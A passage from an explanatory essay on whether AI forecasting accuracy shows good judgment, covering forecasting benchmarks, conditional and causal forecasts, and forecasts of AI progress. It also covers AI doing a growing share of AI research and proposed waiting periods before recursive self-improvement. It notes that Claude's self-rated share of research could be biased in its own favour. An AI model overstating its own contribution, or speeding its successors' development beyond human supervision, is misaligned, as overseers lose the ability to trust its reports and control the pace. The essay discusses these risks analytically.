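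The gains of 4 to 12 percentage points on an even market in the last column understate how useful such an AI would be. The AI doesn't know which events will happen, so it can't raise its forecasts for only those. To average 54% on the events that happen while staying well calibrated, it could split the market's 50% events into two equal groups and correctly give one group a 64% chance and the other 36%. Of the events that happen, 64% would come from the first group, so their average forecast would be 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. At the top of Alexander's range, the groups would be at about 75% and 25%. The Brier score on these questions would fall from 0.25 to 0.23 at the low end of the range and 0.19 at the high end.

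Goel and colleagues thought that improvements of a few percent would rarely matter in politics or business, because a forecast is only one part of a decision and the other parts have errors too. Alexander finds 4 points exciting, since he usually consults a market to learn whether something is nearer 55% or 75%. The split into 64% and 36% supports Alexander's view here, because a company that thought a new tariff was equally likely to pass or fail might well plan differently if it learned that the chance of passing was 64%.

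Alexander has several doubts about his own arithmetic. He calls some of it napkin math and says it relied more and more on AI. His scale is logarithmic, which could hide the effect he is looking for. Samotsvety's score of 50 comes from a track record that he describes as something of an advertisement, and one reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic. An AI gave him an estimate that perfect chess would be three to five pawns better than a grandmaster's, but he couldn't understand why.

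The estimates describe what a lead of a certain size would look like. They don't measure how random world events are, so even if their arithmetic were perfect, they wouldn't be evidence that such a lead is likely or unlikely.

Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch and sells AI forecasts, also thinks AI can become much better than people at forecasting. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he says that superforecasters tend to disagree because they think their own forecasts are nearly optimal. Both he and the superforecasters have an incentive to believe their own view. Schwarz admits he can't prove his, but he expects that over the next year AI will start making very accurate forecasts that people can't follow.

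The room for improvement probably also varies by question. Alexander's example of a question with a lot of room is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who understood AI and economics perfectly might know nearly everything needed to answer it, barring an asteroid strike. At the other extreme, Schwarz says not even an oracle could predict the exact weather in one cubic meter of air three weeks from now.

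### Frontier models at the 2026 World Cup

If the best models were close to the lowest possible error, they should get similar scores and do worst on the most evenly balanced questions. *WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in six leading models' predictions for all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. Each model had web search, a long file on both teams, and the longest reasoning its developer allowed. The models picked the right result (win, draw or loss after 90 minutes) in 61.5% to 66.3% of matches, averaging 63.9%. Always picking the bookmaker's favorite would have been right in 64.4% of matches.

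| Round | Matches | Models' average | Bookmaker's favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group stage | 72 | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Round of 32 | 16 | 86.5% | 81.2% |
| Round of 16 | 8 | 52.1% | 75.0% |
| Quarter-finals | 4 | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Last four matches | 4 | 8.3% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy depended on how one-sided a match was, not on how much the models knew, since the models had the most information about the teams in the later rounds. However, the last two rows cover only eight matches. In the round of 16, the favorites did much better than the models, so bad luck in close matches can't fully explain the models' results there.

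*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), a separate study of the same tournament, used probabilities, which are more informative than picks. Four models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and the other eight matches were nearly even according to the betting market. On a Brier score that adds up the errors for all three results, where lower is better, the market scored 0.469 and the models scored 0.471 to 0.483. Giving each result a one-third chance would have scored 0.667.

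The models may have been close together because they were using the same betting odds. Claude cited the betting market in all of its forecasts and Gemini in only 12%, but Gemini's probabilities still followed the market's closely. Either Gemini used the odds without citing them, or football news led it to similar probabilities. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that developers hadn't trained any of these models for the task, and that similar training produced similar habits.

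Forecasters can also get similar scores because they all lack the same information. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude models on resolved Polymarket questions without letting them search. On up to 1,502 of the more recent questions, all four scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the newer versions were no better than the older ones. Search usually improves forecasts, so the models probably scored alike because they lacked access to news, not because they had reached the lowest possible score. Li and colleagues say they don't know how much better a forecaster could have done.

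### How the indicator saturates

Near the floor, large improvements in a forecaster's probabilities barely change the score. In the earlier test with a floor of 0.149, a forecaster who halves a typical error from 20 percentage points to 10 improves the Brier score from 0.189 to 0.159. Halving the error again, to 5 points, improves the score by only 0.0075, and halving it once more, to 2.5 points, improves the score by less than 0.002.

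Those last gains would also be very hard to detect. That test would need about 470 questions to have an 80% chance of telling a perfect forecaster from one who is always 10 percentage points off, and about 1,900 if the weaker forecaster were only 5 points off. Metaculus compares bots with Pros on about 100 questions a season.

A plateau in forecasting scores would therefore not show whether AI's judgment was still improving. A model could be getting better at noticing which questions matter, weighing conflicting goals or deciding when to act without affecting its Brier score. Its probabilities could also be improving by too little to measure. Kapoor and Narayanan would have been right about forecasting, but finding out whether AI was becoming a better adviser would require a different test.

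If the bots pulled well ahead of the Pros on the same questions, that would show that people had not reached the limit of possible accuracy and that AI had come closer to it.

### Telling a floor from a limit of the models

A supposed floor is easier to disprove than to confirm. The level where everyone else has stalled isn't the floor if one forecaster reliably beats it on the same questions with the same information.

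Researchers can also test whether forecasts have room to improve without waiting for a better forecaster. Mixing other forecasts into a perfect set of probabilities can't improve it, so if a mixture of two forecasts reliably beats both, neither had reached the floor, the lowest achievable error. Prediction market prices had room to improve in 2025, because mixing in forecasts from Bridgewater's AI made them more accurate. Metaculus could run the same test by averaging its Pro and bot teams' forecasts. If the average did no better, that would be weaker evidence of a floor, because both teams might have relied on the same sources. At the World Cup, a majority vote of Wang and colleagues' six models was no more accurate than the best single model, but all six had predicted the same result in 76% of matches.

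The most useful comparison would be between questions that depend mostly on future accidents, such as elections, and questions that depend mostly on existing facts that are hard to work out. Schwarz suggests drug trials, where even modestly better predictions would be worth billions of dollars. Whether a drug works depends largely on biology that is already fixed when the trial begins. If AI stayed level with the best people on elections but moved far ahead of specialists on drug trials, that would suggest elections can't be predicted much better. If it stalled on both, the limit would more likely be the models themselves.

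## Whether accuracy carries over to harder judgments

Even if AI becomes much better than human forecasters at predicting elections and drug trials, people who want its advice usually need more than the probability of a clearly defined event next month. A minister wants to know what a policy would change, where a trend might lead in ten years, and which dangers nobody has asked about yet. High scores in forecasting tournaments are a sign of judgment only if the forecasters who earn them also tend to do well on problems like these.

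### Forecasting skill and good decisions in people

In people, the traits that go with accurate forecasting closely resemble good judgment. Mellers and colleagues linked accuracy to intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness and frequent updating. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reviews later research on business with similar findings. MBA students who considered more distinct factors were better at predicting which new ventures would succeed. Updating on new information also improved predictions of how industries would develop, particularly when people changed their minds by about as much as probability theory requires. But entrepreneurs with more experience of execution were worse at predicting how long a product would take to reach the market.

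These studies and Tetlock's tournaments scored predictions rather than decisions. The tournament results therefore don't show whether superforecasters would run a ministry well. Csaszar and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Bloom and others in which firms with better foresight were more productive. That evidence is more relevant, but well-run firms may simply be better at both forecasting and production.

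More accurate forecasts may also not lead to better decisions, because the Brier score penalizes errors only by their size, while a decision-maker cares mostly about errors that change whether to act. Suppose evacuating a town costs $1 million, and a flood would cost $10 million if everyone stayed. The town should evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. If the true chance is 12% and a forecaster says 8%, the error adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, but the town makes the wrong choice. If the true chance is 40% and the forecaster says 60%, the error adds 0.04, 25 times as much, but the town evacuates either way.

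Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said at a conference that predictions should take her up to the point of decision, and that a person should then be responsible for what happens next (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). On that view, as long as the person using it had good judgment, a very accurate AI could be useful without having good judgment itself.

### Conditional forecasts

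A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Much policy advice takes this form, and several companies already sell conditional AI forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a system that forecasts the outcome with and without the condition, making both forecasts together so that they stay consistent.

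Consistent answers can still be wrong. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions around late 2025 and found it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. He gives no figures, but says the models didn't seem to fully understand the concept. In November 2026, the researchers he spoke to still thought AI was worse at this than top superforecasters. They wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person, but hoped to measure this properly within a few months.

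The nearest detailed numbers come from the first round of ForecastBench in 2024. Half the questions that models answered in that round were about pairs of events, as Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, explain. The models had to give the probability that both events would happen, that only the first would, that only the second would, and that neither would. A conditional forecast follows from these by division:

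P(Y if X happens) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If X has a 40% chance of happening, and X and Y have a 10% chance of both happening, then the chance of Y if X happens is 10% divided by 40%, or 25%. Dividing by 40% makes errors bigger, so a model that is right about X but puts the chance of both at 15% is wrong by 5 percentage points about the pair and by 12.5 points about the conditional probability.

Karger and colleagues multiplied each group's forecasts for the single events, as if the events were independent, rather than asking people about the pairs. This put people at a disadvantage because some events, such as a recession and a stock market crash, are far from independent. People still did much better. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) on questions from databases. The scores for pairs are calculated from the published averages.

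| Forecaster | Single events | Pairs of events |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | about 0.08 |
| General public | 0.153 | about 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.161 | about 0.18 |
| Giving every possibility the same chance | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

GPT-4o was almost as accurate as the public on single events. On pairs of events, it was barely better than giving each of the four possible outcomes 25%. It could have matched the public fairly closely by multiplying its forecasts for the two events, so those forecasts were probably good enough but it combined them badly.

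GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one can multiply the probabilities with a line of code. But multiplying only works for unrelated events, and people ask conditional questions because they think the events are related. The Institute's later test suggests that newer models still had trouble with such questions in 2025.

Improvement may also be slow because conditional forecasts produce little feedback. Nobody can score one unless the condition comes true. If the conditions have a 10% chance on average, 1,000 questions yield about 100 scores, roughly as many as Metaculus gets from one season of comparing bots with Pros. Prediction markets have to refund traders when a condition fails, which is partly why they offer few of these questions.

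### Causal forecasts and the Freeciv test

A perfect conditional forecast can still mislead a voter. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. Voters might elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it might then stay bad for reasons unrelated to the Democrats.

Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose the winner makes no difference at all to the economy:

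| Economy in 2026 | Chance | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 20% |

Democrats win 60% of the time, and in two-thirds of those cases the economy was already bad. If they win, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is therefore 2/3 × 70% + 1/3 × 20%, or about 53%. When Republicans win, the economy was already bad in only a quarter of cases, so the chance is about 33%. A perfect forecaster would report a gap of about 20 percentage points, and a voter might blame the Democrats for it, even though they have no effect on the economy.

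A causal forecast would give the chance of a bad economy if someone could decide the election and leave everything else alone. To calculate it, the forecaster compares like with like, looking at each state of the 2026 economy separately and then averaging by how likely each state is:

P(Y if we make X happen) = Σ P(Y given X and z) × P(z)

Here z stands for the state of the economy in 2026. The answer is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20%, or 45%, whichever party wins.

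Forecasters of real elections have to allow for many more circumstances, such as wars and tariffs. Ten yes-or-no circumstances can combine in 1,024 ways. No human team would make that many forecasts, but an AI could at modest cost. Alexander says at least one company does something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works.

The method depends on the right list of circumstances. Leaving out something that affects both the vote and the economy brings back the original mistake. Including something that the winner changes is also a mistake. If the forecaster compared only cases with the same tax rates after the election, the answer would leave out any harm or good the Democrats did through taxes. Someone has to decide what belongs on the list, and the outcome can't show whether they were right, because nobody can see what would have happened if the other side had won.

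In a computer game, researchers can observe both outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. An AI forecaster gets about 300 lines of text and some maps describing the state of a game at turn 60. It then answers questions such as whether a civilization called the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and the researchers run the game to find out.

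For causal questions, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, change one thing, and run the changed copy. They then check whether a model forecasts the changed game more accurately when it knows about the change. They have tried switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Knowing about the change helped all nine models in the main comparison, so the models evidently had some idea of what the changes would do. The average gain was between 0.029 and 0.057 for the republic and between 0.013 and 0.062 for the gold.

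Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine, did worse in a separate check. Its Brier score was 0.169 without an "if" clause and 0.165 with one that changed nothing. When the clause was about becoming a republic, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but Opus also appears to have badly misjudged the effects of becoming a republic.

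It is too early to compare AI with people on this test. Lee and colleagues describe the causal pilots as demonstrations, and the only human data come from ten people who answered 24 ordinary questions about numbers. The ten people's combined forecast was no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The game's civilizations also follow fixed rules, so the test doesn't cover how people adapt when someone changes a policy.

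The ordinary Freeciv questions give some evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over to an unfamiliar world. Across the thirty models scored on both Freeciv and ForecastBench's database questions, the rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation with an index of general capability was similar, at 0.48. The better real-world forecasters therefore tended to be better at Freeciv, but perhaps only because stronger models are better at most things. Forecasting scores could still serve as an indicator if that were the reason. The weak correlation is a bigger problem, because many models ranked well on one test and poorly on the other.

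### Long-range forecasts

Forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong, but on a question about ten years from now, they have to wait ten years to find out. ForecastBench includes questions that far ahead, but the ten-year forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024 can't be scored until 2034.

Practice on short-term questions may not help much with long-term ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, a 2023 essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, argues that it could even teach bad habits. For example, a forecaster might learn to expect slow change, which works well for predictions about next month but possibly badly for the next 20 years.

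Rare disasters make the problem worse. If a major pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is about a two-in-three chance of going 20 years without one. In that case, a forecaster who said 0% every year would have a perfect score, and one who correctly said 2% would look slightly worse. Training a model on those 20 years would teach it to ignore pandemics.

The essay also cites evidence on human experts. In Tetlock's early research, their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. A more recent study of slow-moving trends in world politics found that experts' 25-year forecasts had a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect. How good that score is depends on how often the events happened. If about 8% of them did, someone who answered 8% to every question would have scored about the same.

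Forecasts about Freeciv games can be scored without a long wait, because a computer can play out the rest of a game straight away. The nine models in the main comparison had an average Brier score of 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.287 for 150 turns and 0.264 for 210 turns. At the two longer ranges, they would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The problem was overconfidence rather than misreading the reports, since the models were almost perfect on questions whose answers were in the text. When forecasting how much gold a civilization would have, models gave a low figure and put the chance of the true amount falling below it at 10%. At the longest ranges, this happened about half the time.

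These models were from 2025 and had no search or scaffolds, so the best bots of 2026 might do better. But the result is a reason not to assume that a forecaster who does well over a month will know how uncertain to be about a decade. Lee and colleagues also suggest replaying each game many times with different random events. This would give the true probability of each outcome, and therefore the irreducible error, which nobody can measure in the real world.

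### Strategic choices

Investing in a new company is a small strategic choice with a measurable outcome. Csaszar and colleagues chose 30 American technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025. They gave AI models and people the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far, and asked which projects would raise the most. They published all the predictions before the results were known.

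Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, with each person making three. Three investors who had finished or nearly finished MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without software.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by its top five picks, as a share of the best possible |
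|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| The managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Gemini was clearly better than the managers at ranking the projects (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor was large but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, while the investor was the best of only three people, so luck probably raised Gemini's score more than the investor's. None of these people were superforecasters, and most of the managers were earning $7.50 for a short online task. In a second test on 26 other projects, with no human forecasters, the models were somewhat less accurate, but mostly the same models did well.

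The last column of the table gives a real example of a more accurate forecaster making worse choices. The managers ranked the projects poorly, but their top five raised 85% of what the best possible five would have. The best investor was much more accurate overall, but that investor's top five raised only 50%. The projects raised between $10 and about $480,000, so finding the few big successes mattered far more than ranking the failures correctly. With so few big successes, the managers may have been lucky. Still, an investor who hired forecasters by their overall accuracy could easily have hired the wrong ones.

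Csaszar and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, tended to make better predictions. Scores on a coding benchmark were not reliably linked to better predictions, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the AI models despite being among the strongest on most common tests. The comparison included only 19 models, so the pattern could change with more, but it fits the view that progress in programming is a poor guide to this kind of judgment.

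Picking promising projects is only a small part of strategy. Nobody in the study had to allow for a rival's response, carry out a plan, or come up with new options. Csaszar and colleagues cite research by Allen and McDonald in which AI made better decisions than people in simulated businesses. That research tests choices directly, but simulations with clear payoffs are still very different from the situations Dai wants advice on, such as whether and how to arrange an international pause in AI development.

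An adviser also has to improve other people's decisions. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone, so an investor who compromised with the AI would have been less accurate than one who adopted its ranking. But *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that AI assistants made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the assistant was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from discussing the question at all, and people's forecasts might improve even if the AI lacks good judgment.

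### Choosing the questions

In all the tests so far, forecasters answered questions that someone else chose. Good Judgment says that no benchmark measures how well a forecaster works out what to ask, the skill Gardner meant to illustrate with his example about terrorism in September 2001.

In at least one informal trial, Adler asked four chatbots to write forecasting questions about the war in Ukraine. He described the results in late 2025 in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (Adler, 2025). ChatGPT kept proposing questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia has a veto. Gemini's questions relied on exact casualty counts being available. Claude wrote a question about whether sanctions would pass a 50% threshold without saying how to measure them, and Grok wrote questions that nobody could settle until long after the fighting was over. Adler leads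 the team that writes questions for Good Judgment, so he has a stake in the answer, and he didn't score the chatbots or compare them with people. He also expected them to improve.

Most of those faults are in the wording. Software can now write thousands of clear questions, as Chandak and colleagues did to train their model. Deciding which questions are worth asking is harder, and people often do it badly too. The 2023 essay on AI forecasting complains that a Metaculus tournament on AI progress included a question on how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030, which is easy to count but unlikely to change anyone's plans. Ezra Karger, who leads ForecastBench, made a similar point at the Harvard conference, saying researchers should start with questions policymakers care about rather than with the academic literature.

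Forecasters can measure how useful a question is by how much its answer would change their estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance of a disaster, and two questions each have an even chance of a "yes". If the first question's answer would move the estimate to 9% or 1%, and the second's would move it to 5.5% or 4.5%, the first is much more informative.

The Forecasting Research Institute used this idea in a project that ended in 2023. Its researchers asked experts which events would change their minds about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and turned those events into forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their own views. On average, the questions from the interviews that would resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025).

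This only shows what eight people think would change their minds, and they may be wrong. But the same method could be used to rate questions written by an AI, and getting a result wouldn't take years. A model that regularly wrote more informative questions than the experts would show a part of judgment that Brier scores can't measure.

### Forecasts about AI itself

An AI that helped steer AI development would need to be good at forecasting AI. People with excellent forecasting records on other subjects have done badly on this one, including the superforecasters in Todd's comparison.

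Epoch AI scored the predictions of 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025 about how far AI would get by the end of that year. Most had some experience in the field, and half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
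| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

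The forecasters did well on benchmarks, apart from Cybench, and much worse on what AI would do in the world. Their revenue forecast started from a figure that was a few months out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Even if they had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple, their forecast would have been only $19 billion. They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biological work.

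Even people who expected very fast progress were wrong, mostly on the measures with the least past data. Strategic advice would depend more on those measures than on benchmark scores.

Superforecasters also seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Their median forecast was that AI would pass them by 2028, and five months after they made it, AI was roughly level with them on ForecastBench. AI isn't clearly ahead yet, so their forecast could still be about right. Bastani and colleagues did better by simply extending a trend line.

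The habits of good forecasters may be part of the problem. Forecasters usually do better by assuming that the world changes slowly, and Metaculus includes this advice in its bots' instructions, but AI has been an exception for several years. According to the 2023 essay, forecasters also can't give the right probability to something they haven't thought of, and few people foresaw the rise of language models.

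AI forecasters seem to have made the same mistake, but there is much less evidence for this. Alexander says both the top human and the top AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. By the end of November, AI had solved two, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

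A 5% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. But events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so one miss can't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. Even many misses may be weaker evidence than they seem, because questions about AI in the same year all depend on how fast AI improves that year, and one surprise can make nearly all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. Alexander says some experts don't think there is a special problem with forecasting AI, but this is harder to believe because the misses went the same way several years in a row.

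Alexander doesn't give separate scores for people and AI, so we can't tell which did worse. The bots' errors may also not be independent of people's. Bots read what human forecasters write and often look at market prices, so they may have picked up people's caution about AI. A bot's knowledge of AI also comes partly from training data that are months old, which is a bigger handicap on this subject than on most. If old data caused the errors, better search might help. If bots are instead relying on the rule that things change slowly, they could keep getting better at forecasting elections and oil prices while staying just as wrong about AI.

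The table below collects the evidence on each kind of judgment. "Unmeasured" means there is no scored comparison with skilled people.

| Kind of judgment | AI compared with the best people | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range questions with clear answers | Level | ForecastBench and Metaculus, 2026 |
| Conditional forecasts | Behind | The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 test; researchers' opinion in November 2026 |
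| Causal forecasts | Unmeasured | Freeciv pilots without a human comparison |
| Forecasts years ahead | Unmeasured | Too few results; models overconfident in Freeciv |
| Picking promising ventures | Ahead of ordinary managers; unmeasured against top forecasters | 30 Kickstarter projects |
| Strategy against rivals who respond | Unmeasured | Simulated businesses only |
| Choosing which questions to ask | Unmeasured | Adler's informal trial, which went badly for AI |
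| Forecasting AI progress | Unmeasured | Both have guessed too low, with no separate scores |

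## Whether judgment is arriving in time

Several kinds of judgment in that table could stay unmeasured for years. How much this matters depends on when people will need good advice from AI. They may need it before AI does most of the research that produces better AI, because progress could then become too fast for people to supervise. They may also need it before making any choice about AI that they couldn't easily reverse.

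### AI doing most AI research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect assessing its own contribution. If those ratings favor Claude, both figures are too high, but a constant bias wouldn't explain such a steep rise.

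Two figures are too few to establish a trend, but they show how near the deadline could be. A straight line through them reaches 50% in about February 2027. New technology often spreads slowly at first and fastest in the middle, and a standard S-shaped curve reaches 50% by about October 2026. The true date could be much later than either, because Anthropic probably handed over the easiest work first.

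The share of work that AI leads doesn't show how much faster the research is going. To estimate that, METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

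The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, took METR's estimate to mean that AI was progressing about 1.7 times faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best without AI. The most bullish of them had previously given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029, so this is a large change based mainly on one uncertain estimate.

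Naam's figures from inside OpenAI are a reason for doubt. According to them, the tasks AI could reliably complete there were far shorter than benchmarks implied. Naam adds that task length also grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026.

AI research takes judgment, for example in deciding which experiment to run next, so AI may not be able to do most of it without acquiring some. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The article inconsistently describes the score as doing better than the researcher and as matching the researcher's judgment, but the increase would be an improvement either way.

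METR's own tests in November were less encouraging. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing the next step in a project someone else has set up is easier than working out what is worth testing. Neither skill is enough to judge whether a company should be speeding up its research at all.

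### A waiting period before AI builds the next AI

That decision could soon have a deadline. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require AI companies to wait before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people taking part or understanding what is happening. Amodei opposes a pause in AI development but wants companies to "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

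If a company uses a stronger model to build the next one, that decision may be hard to reverse. The company would soon have a better model and would know how it had built it. Competitors would have a reason to do the same, even if the first company later regretted it.

A waiting period would also let a model give advice before it starts to speed up research. The ban would cover only work on making future models more capable, so a company could spend the 60 to 90 days asking the new model for forecasts and checking how good they were. But ForecastBench shows a new system's overall score only after 50 days, so a 60-day wait would leave ten days to act on it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models as an experiment, which would end long before the score appeared.

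Making researchers wait before using a new AI model could delay superintelligence by more than twice the length of the wait, but still only by months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The results are similar, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other.

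AI matched the best human forecasters 6 to 12 months after it won olympiad gold. If strategic judgment lagged AI's research ability by as much, a delay of two to five months would cover only part of the gap. In September, Amodei suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That would probably cover a lag like forecasting's, but his November proposal wouldn't provide that much time unless the agency made the wait much longer.

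Some critics want far more time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic's offer is like slowing down from 90 km/h to 85. Even if AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The US lead over China isn't that long, so Lifland wants an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

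People on both sides of this dispute need to know how China would respond if American companies stopped. An AI that could answer that question well would be more useful to them than one slightly better at forecasting elections.

### What a lag costs as progress speeds up

A delay of a few months matters more when AI is improving quickly. Suppose good judgment always arrives 12 months after the research ability it is meant to guide. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every D months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of

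2^(L/D)

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, METR's older estimate, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, during a 12-month lag. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2³, or 8. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 6 months | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
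| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

In November 2026, the longest time horizon was about one work week. Another year of growth would raise it to a little over three weeks at the older rate, or about ten at the current rate. At the current rate, someone who waited that year for better advice would then be making decisions about an AI that could do about ten weeks of work on its own, at least on the kind of task METR measures.

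*METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year when METR updated its tasks in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget and could no longer expand so fast. METR's latest figure doesn't show a slowdown yet.

A lag in judgment has to get shorter to do no more harm than it used to. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows 3.3-fold in about 6.2 months, so judgment would have to arrive in roughly half the time.

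If AI speeds up all AI research, whatever improves judgment should speed up too. If the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.5 and the lag fell from 12 months to 6, growth during the lag would still be 3.3-fold. Forecasting's lag behind mathematics was shorter at the harder milestones than at the easier ones, although that difference depends heavily on which milestones were chosen.

Other parts of the lag take time no matter how fast AI companies work. A forecast about next year takes a year to score. Governments need time to learn which advisers to trust, and Gooen expects that trust to grow slowly even when the forecasts are good. As research speeds up, these delays will probably make up a larger share of the lag.

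The arithmetic also relies on task length, which is only a loose measure of what is at stake. A task ten times as long isn't ten times as dangerous, and a model that can port a large program may be no better at persuading a minister or designing a weapon.

### Early enough or too late

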